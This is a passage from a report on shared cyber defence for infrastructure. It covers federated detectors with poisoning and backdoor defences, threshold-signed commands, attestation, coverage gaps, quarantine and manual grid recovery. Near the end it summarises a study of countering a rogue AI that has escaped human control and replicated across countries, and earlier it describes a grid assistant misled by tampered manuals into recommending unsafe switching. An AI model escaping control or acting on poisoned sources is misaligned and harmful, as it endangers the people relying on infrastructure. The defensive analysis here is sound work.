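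This protection multiplied the communication by about 19, though the total for all ten sites was still under 2 megabytes a round. An office connection can easily handle that, but a satellite link to a remote well may not be able to. The researchers also replaced some of the cryptography with idealised stand-ins, so part of the overhead is an estimate. The detector was tiny, with 2,319 adjustable numbers. The proof that the arithmetic works covers models with up to about 524,000 of them, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. For now, these methods suit small detectors, not the language models that would run much of a shared defence.

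Members can instead add random noise to their updates (differential privacy). *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong noise cut the overall detection score from 0.95 to 0.74. Detection of rare attacks fell most. The detector found about half the samples of one rare type and one of the five samples of the rarest. With less noise it found at least four of the five. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) reports a much smaller drop, from 0.65 to 0.62. The difference may be because Tory and colleagues combined the noise with a rule that takes the median of all updates, which can discard the unusual ones that carry information about rare attacks. The two teams also used different data and scores, so it isn't safe to assume in advance that noise will reduce detection only slightly.

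### A dishonest member

A member, or an intruder in its systems, can poison the shared model by sending harmful updates. In the oilfield simulation, two of the ten sites reversed their updates and made them four times as large. With simple averaging of the updates, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.09.

Aljumaily and colleagues prevented most of this damage with a filter that works on the secret parts. It rejects an update that is too large, or that differs too much in direction from an update the servers compute from a small set of trusted data. With the filter, the score stayed at 0.70. When the filter instead compared updates with the previous round's average, an attacker who knew the rule steered that average until the filter rejected 85 per cent of honest updates, and the score dropped to 0.01.

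Filters can also reject updates from the members a shared defence most needs, the sites with unusual traffic, which are the most likely to know about a rare attack. A well-known alternative called multi-Krum keeps the updates that are most similar to one another, which requires reading them. Against an attacker who controlled three of the ten sites, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.64 for the best private version, although the attack wasn't designed to beat multi-Krum. But it accepted only 41 per cent of updates from the sites with the most unusual traffic, compared with 94 per cent from typical ones.

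Backdoors are harder to stop. A dishonest member trains its copy of the detector to treat any attack with a secret mark, such as an odd combination of traffic values, as harmless. The shared detector can then miss those attacks while working normally on everything else. In the oilfield simulation, every marked attack got through despite the filter. Extra limits on the updates and added noise reduced the share that got through to 15 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy.

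Tusar and Sazid tested backdoor defences on three sets of network data. When the mark that triggers the backdoor was strong, every defence failed on two of the sets, while on the third the defences cut the attacker's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to between 40 and 59 per cent. When the mark was faint, the best defence cut the rate from 40 to 10 per cent. A check that was given the mark in advance also worked well, but real defenders won't know the mark, and Tusar and Sazid argue that much of the success reported in earlier studies depends on assuming they do.

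Crude poisoning is easier to catch. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) had one of three members mislabel 60 per cent of its training data. That member's own accuracy fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent while the shared detector stayed stable, so a sudden drop in one member's results is a useful warning sign. But the shared detector was a collection of decision trees, and an averaged model could react differently.

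The usual form of averaging gives more weight to members with more data. *Federated Naive Bayes with Real Mixture of Gaussians and Institutional Governance Regularization* (2026) argues that this lets a large, badly secured member outweigh a small, careful one, and proposes using security audits to set the weights. A simpler precaution is to cap each member's weight. If a hospital chain supplies 60 per cent of the data but its weight is capped at 10 per cent, an intruder there has far less influence.

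A backdoor in a shared detector works by suppressing alarms. Each member should therefore also keep a detector trained only on its own data, and use the shared one to add alarms but never to cancel them. This produces more false alarms, but the limits on what an automated defence may do will contain most of the harm they cause.

### Commands that need five members out of seven

Machines can check a digital signature before they obey a command, so whoever holds the signing key controls them. A threshold signature divides that key among several members. Under a 5-of-7 rule, at least five of the seven members must sign each command, so four dishonest or compromised members can't issue one by themselves.

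*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one way to do this. In the first round, each signer commits to fresh random numbers. In the second, each signer uses its share of the key to produce part of a signature, and a coordinator combines the parts. The result looks like an ordinary Schnorr signature, so machines that already accept that type need no new software to check it.

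The same rule lets any three members block a command by refusing or simply not answering. Suppose that intruders control each member with a probability of 5 per cent, that each member fails to answer in time with a probability of 10 per cent, and that members fail independently:

| Signatures needed | Intruders can issue a command | Silence blocks a command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
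| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00001% | 15% |

Moving from four signatures to five makes a false command about 30 times less likely and a blocked one about nine times more likely. It also adds delay. If the seven members answer after 1, 2, 5, 10, 40, 90 and 600 minutes, a command that needs four signatures goes out after 10 minutes and one that needs five after 40. The likelihoods depend heavily on the members being independent of one another. If five members keep their shares with the same cloud provider, one break-in there could be enough to issue a false command. If three members belong to the same alliance, they can together block any command that needs five signatures.

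This is far too slow for isolating an infected laptop. It suits rare decisions with wide effects, such as adding an action to the permitted list or installing a new version of the AI model. Stopping the defence should take fewer signatures than starting it, perhaps two of the seven. Members should also keep the right to refuse a validly signed command on their own machines, because a valid signature proves only that enough members approved the command. CrowdStrike's faulty update would have crashed just as many computers if five members had approved it without testing it.

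The internet's naming system already uses shared control for its most important key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires seven "crypto officers" at each site. They come from the technical community and hold keys to safe deposit boxes containing the credentials that activate the signing device. A speaker at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) said that three of the seven must come together, though he called this a simplification. Unlike in a threshold signature scheme, the device holds the whole signing key. These sessions are routine, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) records one in Virginia on 30 April.

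At each session, the officers approve signatures for a whole quarter, at least 33 days before the quarter begins. Members of a shared defence could likewise sign a small set of emergency commands in advance, each with an expiry date and strict conditions, so that the slow approval is over before an attack starts.

Formal standards for threshold signatures will take longer. The document by Connolly and colleagues is informational and not an official internet standard. The American standards agency NIST issued a call for threshold methods in January 2026 (*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, by Brandão and Peralta). By mid-October, teams had presented 60 previews, but NIST had not confirmed the deadlines for full submissions.

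### Proving what a machine runs

Attestation lets one member remotely check the software on another's machine. As the machine starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, and a security chip records the fingerprints. The checking member sends a new random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprints, using a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. The checking member then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. Because the random number is new for each check, the machine can't reuse an answer from when its software was approved.

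A correct attestation answer shows which software started, but not whether somebody configured it sensibly or broke into it afterwards. Many pump controllers lack the chip that attestation needs. Attestation is also weakest against the machine's owner, whom a distrustful member most wants to check. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract Intel attestation keys from a server in their possession. An owner with such keys could forge the answers.

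Public tamper-evident logs make it hard to change past entries unnoticed. The log's operator computes a fingerprint of every entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, and publishes it. Anyone who later changes an entry also changes this final fingerprint, so it no longer matches the published one. To check that a log of a million entries includes a particular attestation, a member needs only about 20 fingerprints. Members must also compare the final fingerprints they receive, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.

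Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose wrongly issued certificates. Aljumaily and colleagues used the same structure to let each site verify that the shared model included its accepted updates. Their audit couldn't show that the servers had been right to accept or reject an update, because a log preserves false entries as well as true ones.

### Finding the machines that nobody registered

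Attestation and logs cover only the machines on the register, and cryptography on those machines cannot reveal any that were left off. If a country's infrastructure has 10,000 machines but the country registers only 8,000, and all of those send perfect attestations every day, compliance is 100 per cent but coverage is at most 80 per cent.

Researchers studying how to verify international AI agreements face the same difficulty with secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for them with inspections, satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a register of the facilities that make AI chips. These are proposals, although nuclear inspectors have long used some of the methods routinely.

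Only some of the methods for finding undeclared AI hardware carry over to infrastructure security. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power, but a gateway in a pumping station fits in a cupboard. Suppliers' records are more promising. If a manufacturer has sold 1,200 gateways in a country and the register lists 900, somebody should look for the other 300, though the owners may have scrapped some. Old or second-hand equipment is harder to trace, and far more companies make controllers than make advanced AI chips. The remedy for unverified equipment must also differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have operators switch off AI hardware that inspectors can't adequately verify, but a hospital can't do that with its ventilators. Most operators with unregistered machines have forgotten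 them and have no reason to hide them, so asking them and offering help will turn up many of the machines.

Scanning from outside is the cheapest check, though laws limit testing of other people's systems. It finds only machines that can be reached from the internet and misses those behind a firewall, so it can't give a total count. The unregistered machines it does find are among the easiest to attack, so they should get help first.

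Inspections can estimate how many relevant machines a country has if the inspectors choose sites independently of the defence's register. For example, they could pick water utilities at random from the list of licence holders and count every relevant machine. If they find 200 machines and 150 are on the register, about 75 per cent of all machines are probably registered. With 8,000 on the register, the country would have about 10,700. With sampling error alone, the registered share could be anywhere from 69 to 81 per cent, and the real uncertainty is larger because machines at the same utility tend to be alike. Rivals would accept the result more easily if the inspectors came from a neutral body or from several members together.

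Incident reports also provide an estimate of the share of machines that are unregistered. If 12 of the 40 machines that attackers broke into last year were unregistered, the share might be around 30 per cent. Attackers prefer weak machines, which pushes this figure up, while operators outside the defence may be less likely to report a break-in, which pushes it down. Employees and maintenance contractors could use a confidential channel to report machines that scanners and inspectors do not reach, such as a forgotten gateway that a contractor still services.

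## Protecting infrastructure while coverage is incomplete

Some operators and states will stay outside any shared defence, and some machines will never appear on its register. Defenders should choose carefully whom to cover first, because covering a few well-chosen operators can matter more than covering many picked at random.

### Covering the best-connected points first

A site with many connections is doubly dangerous in a worm outbreak. More neighbours can infect it, and it can then infect more of them. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, worked out how much this matters. In their model, an infected site passes the worm to each healthy neighbour at a rate λ, recovers after one unit of time on average, and can then catch the worm again. If k is the number of connections a site has, the outbreak keeps going when

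λ × (average of k²) ÷ (average of k) > 1

Suppose a network has 100 sites and λ is 0.25. If every site has close to the average of 3.8 connections, the left side is about 0.95 and the worm dies out. Now suppose ten sites have 20 connections each and the other 90 have two. The average is still 3.8, but the left side rises to 2.87 and the worm spreads.

In this uneven network, the coverage needed to stop the worm would rise to 65 per cent if sites were protected at random. Protecting only the ten best-connected sites would stop it at 10 per cent. The other 90 sites have two connections each, and about half of those connections lead to a protected site, so the left side falls to 0.37.

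Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same pattern in simulations. In an artificial network with a few heavily connected points, protecting the best-connected 16 per cent was enough to stop an infection from spreading, while random protection had to cover almost every point. On a 6,313-point map of part of the real internet, protecting a random quarter of the points cut infections by less than half. Targeting brought no advantage in a network where every point had a similar number of connections.

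In the model, protection is perfect and a worm spreads only along the mapped connections, but a worm that tries addresses at random isn't limited to those connections. Defenders also have to know which points are best connected, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani admit that it isn't easy to see how a worldwide body that chose them would work. A shared defence for utilities could start with maintenance contractors and identity providers, since their customer lists show how many operators each can reach.

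A small dialysis clinic may have only two connections and still need protection to keep its patients safe. Size can also be a poor guide to where to start with defences that aren't meant to limit spread. When Lychev and colleagues simulated path validation, deploying it on the largest networks first barely helped.

### Finding the providers with the most infected machines

Infected machines can also be concentrated among a few internet providers. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) studied 138 million internet addresses that had contacted a spam trap (a domain that exists only to collect junk mail) between 2005 and 2008. Infected machines sent most spam at the time, so the addresses roughly showed where those machines were. Ten providers accounted for about 30 per cent of the addresses worldwide, and 50 providers for over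 half. The next 150 added only eight percentage points.

The 50 worst internet providers were mostly established companies that a regulator could easily find. Internet Governance Project's *New Research on How ISPs Could Combat Botnets* (2010) quotes van Eeten as saying they were not the dubious providers that people hear about. The list was also fairly stable, with 34 providers on it in all four years. Providers of similar size differed by a factor of a hundred or more in how many infected machines they had, which means many of the bad ones had plenty of room to improve.

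Suppose ten of a country's 100 providers hold half of its infected machines, and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 90. A programme that covers those ten reaches half the machines, while one that covers ten at random reaches a tenth on average. Adding ten more providers to the targeted programme gains less than six percentage points, and reaching 90 per cent of the machines takes 82 providers. Targeting therefore brings large early gains where security depends on total effort, but it still leaves a long tail of uncovered providers, which matters where security depends on the weakest link.

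A provider's participation also doesn't clean its customers' machines. Van Eeten and colleagues describe a provider with over four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1 per cent of its customers had an infected machine, contacting all 40,000 would take more than three years, even with no new infections. Government pressure may help somewhat. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010) reports that government efforts seemed to reduce infection rates, but Asghari and colleagues later found that national centres had no significant effect on how fast Conficker disappeared.

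The spam data describe home and small-business computers from almost two decades ago, and vulnerable pump controllers may not be as concentrated. A planner can check by sorting scan results and incident reports by supplier and provider.

### Limiting what comes in from uncovered networks

Members can reduce the danger from non-member countries by filtering traffic, but blocking an entire country is rarely worthwhile. Suppose a port's booking system receives 100,000 genuine bookings a day from a non-member country, each worth $20 in profit. It also receives 50 attacks a day from that country, of which one in 100 succeeds and costs $500,000. The attacks cost $250,000 a day on average, while blocking the country would cost $2 million a day in lost profit. If the port blocks only remote logins from that country, it might stop 80 per cent of the attacks and 1 per cent of the bookings, which would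 save $200,000 a day and cost $20,000. The real saving will be smaller, because some attackers will rent a server in a member country.

Segmentation limits the damage after an intruder gets through the filter. The operator divides its network into sections and allows only necessary connections between them. In an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder may be able to reach all of them. If the operator splits the network into ten sections of 100, and an intruder in one section has a 10 per cent chance of getting into each of the other nine, the intruder can reach 190 machines on average.

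Somebody has to keep updating the list of permitted connections, since a missing entry blocks legitimate work and an outdated one leaves attackers a way in. Operators can protect a control network more strictly with a device that lets data out but nothing in. Engineers can then still monitor the pumps from the office, but a contractor who used to fix them remotely has to drive to the site.

Quarantine cuts off an infected machine, or a whole network, until somebody has cleaned it. The largest Dutch internet providers, which together held over 90 per cent of the market, agreed to tackle infected machines on their networks and said they already quarantined some customers. Van Eeten and colleagues found no data on how many customers this affected.

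Narrower blocks can stop working quickly. When some providers blocked the channel that infected machines used to send spam directly, the spam fell but returned to its old volume within about a month because the machines had switched to the providers' own mail servers. Members should check whether a block still works several weeks after imposing it.

Large providers are hard to quarantine because other networks need to reach their millions of customers. Van Eeten and colleagues found that larger providers had slightly fewer infected machines per customer than smaller ones. A fair rule would apply the same limit on infected machines per customer to every provider, but members may need to negotiate with a large provider in cases where they would cut off a small one.

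People who rely on a quarantined network can suffer badly. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025), which concerns governments that cut off their own citizens, points out that a shutdown is easiest in a country with a single mobile provider or only two cables to the outside world. A quarantine imposed from abroad is also easiest in such countries, where people have the fewest alternatives. A complete block would also stop security updates, which would keep machines infected for longer. A quarantine should leave emergency calls, medical services and update servers reachable.

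### Running the grid by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of the systems that three Ukrainian electricity distributors used to operate their substations, and opened circuit breakers to cut off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the software in devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so staff couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power everywhere within about six hours. More than two months later, the control centres still weren't fully working, but customers still had electricity.

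In December 2016, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv through a transmission substation, and staff restored it by hand in little more than an hour. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable equipment that protects the lines from faults, probably so that a hasty restoration would cause physical damage. That part of the attack failed, but it shows why crews should check the protective equipment before they restore power, even though checking delays the restoration.

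Ukraine has also shown that a section of a larger grid can run alone. In the early hours of 24 February 2022, it disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids for a test planned to last three days. Russia invaded a few hours later, and Ukraine never reconnected to them. Its grid ran alone for three weeks, until it joined continental Europe's. Preparing for the test probably helped a great deal, because engineers had already planned how to balance supply and demand without the neighbouring grids.

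Manual operation worked in 2015 and 2016 because the equipment was largely intact and enough people knew how to use it. It can't replace a transformer that a missile has destroyed, and it may be much harder for a utility that has automated its substations and let its field crews go. Suppose a distributor has 60 substations, and a crew needs 45 minutes to reach and restore each one. Fifteen crews would finish in three hours, and five would need nine. If the batteries that power the substations' controls last eight hours, the five crews won't reach and restore the last ten in time.

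Staff also need instructions that an intruder can't alter. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker tampers with the manuals and maintenance notes that a grid operator's AI assistant draws on. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Keeping a printed copy of the switching procedures and checking it at each drill would be a cheap precaution.

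### Estonia's list of what must not fail

No country can rehearse manual operation for every service. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, set out a doctrine for choosing, based on Estonia's experience since the cyber attacks of 2007. They would have a country write into law a short list of functions it can't lose for even an hour, which they call the Minimum Viable State:

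| Tier | Examples | Tolerable disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Grid and water control, emergency lines, core payments, population registers | Minutes |
| Regulated essential services | Wider healthcare, taxes and benefits, ports, large banks | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small firms, local government offices | Best effort, within limits |

A service belongs in the top tier only if the country has no acceptable way to run a reduced version of it. Political importance alone is not enough. For each function in that tier, the government keeps a record of what the function depends on, who supplies it and what replaces it if the supply breaks. An operator then has to use the replacement in regular rehearsals because, as Raieste and colleagues argue, a fallback that hasn't been tested can't be relied on.

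They also want a regulator to be able to force an unsafe service onto its fallback, much as an aviation authority can ground a fleet. The order would have a time limit, and a court could review it. This power wouldn't extend to holdouts abroad, but it would be especially useful against domestic ones, because the regulator could act before an intruder used the gap.

The best evidence for the doctrine comes from 2017, when Estonia suspended the certificates on some 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. The state kept working because people had other ways to prove who they were. The suspension was an orderly precaution, though, with no known attack under way. Senior Estonian officials and staff of Nortal, a company that builds government software, helped write the doctrine, so they aren't neutral judges of how well it works.

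### Trying to shut down the whole internet

The most extreme case under partial coverage is an AI system that has escaped human control and copied itself across many countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such a system threatened humanity or the survival of the US government.

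| Option | How it would work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions at high altitude damage electronics on the ground | Other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike |
| Internet shutdown | Cutting the routes, names or cables that copies of the AI use to spread and coordinate | Too many connections, under too many owners |
| Specialised AI | Programs that use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or hunt it down and delete it | Nobody has built them, and they could escape control too |

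Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions, and metal-clad buildings would still weaken the pulse tenfold. He thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but a program that people can reliably control may be too limited to beat one that nobody controls. Such programs would also have to enter other people's computers around the world, which governments have so far allowed only case by case.

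Shutting down the internet through the domain name system would require the fewest participants. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names, much as Conficker got around blocked names by connecting directly. Withdrawing routes instead would require control of nearly all the largest backbone networks at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

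Physical disconnection would be more thorough. Vermeer counts over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But traffic could still use private links and satellites, and an AI may need only one slow route. Vermeer concludes that a thorough disconnection would require near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and would probably still only slow traffic.

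The success of a worldwide shutdown therefore depends on the country that does the least. Suppose copies of the AI are running in 100 countries, and 95 of those countries disconnect from the internet. The copies in the other five can keep spreading and working together, and can return to the 95 when they reconnect. Even if all 100 countries took part, people would still have to find and delete every copy without the internet to coordinate the work.

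Vermeer's doubts about acting alone are convincing, though his study is a preliminary review with no simulations. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as segmenting networks or cutting power to a data centre, which are the measures most operators can use. A water utility that disconnects its pumps from the internet gains protection whatever other countries do. Vermeer argues that planning before a crisis would let partners coordinate local and national responses.

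Those plans should cover what to do while the culprit is unknown, because an operator can't wait for an answer before isolating its pumps. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide attack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior American officials found that other countries' responses would depend heavily on working out who was responsible.

### Judging a partly covered system

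The number of members says little about how well a partly covered system would withstand an attack. Four measures are more useful:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| The slowest tenth | The patch gap of the slowest 10 per cent of operators |
| Concentration of gaps | The share of all uncovered machines that is in the worst tenth of networks |
| Time to isolate | From the intruder's first entry to confirmed containment |
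| Time to recover | From containment until the essential service works again, by hand if necessary |

The concentration of gaps matters as well as overall coverage. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 machines in 100 equal networks, with 90 per cent coverage. In the first, every network has ten uncovered machines, so the worst tenth of networks holds 10 per cent of the gaps. In the second, ten networks have no protection and hold all the gaps, so a worm could still spread within them. But the second country's gaps are easier to close, because the organisers have to persuade only ten owners. Both counts need to include an estimate of the machines missing from the register.

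Organisers should measure the two times in unannounced drills and, as with patching, look at the slowest tenth as well as the median. Added together, they show how long people might go without a service. Suppose an attack stops a town's pumps as soon as the intruder gets in, and the water tower holds enough for 12 hours. A typical utility takes two hours to isolate the intruder and seven to restart the pumps by hand, a total of nine, so the taps keep running. The slowest tenth take five hours and 11 hours, a total of 16, so their customers have no water for four hours. If the restart takes 11 hours because one crew has to visit every pumping station, a second crew would help those towns more than recruiting another member to the shared defence.
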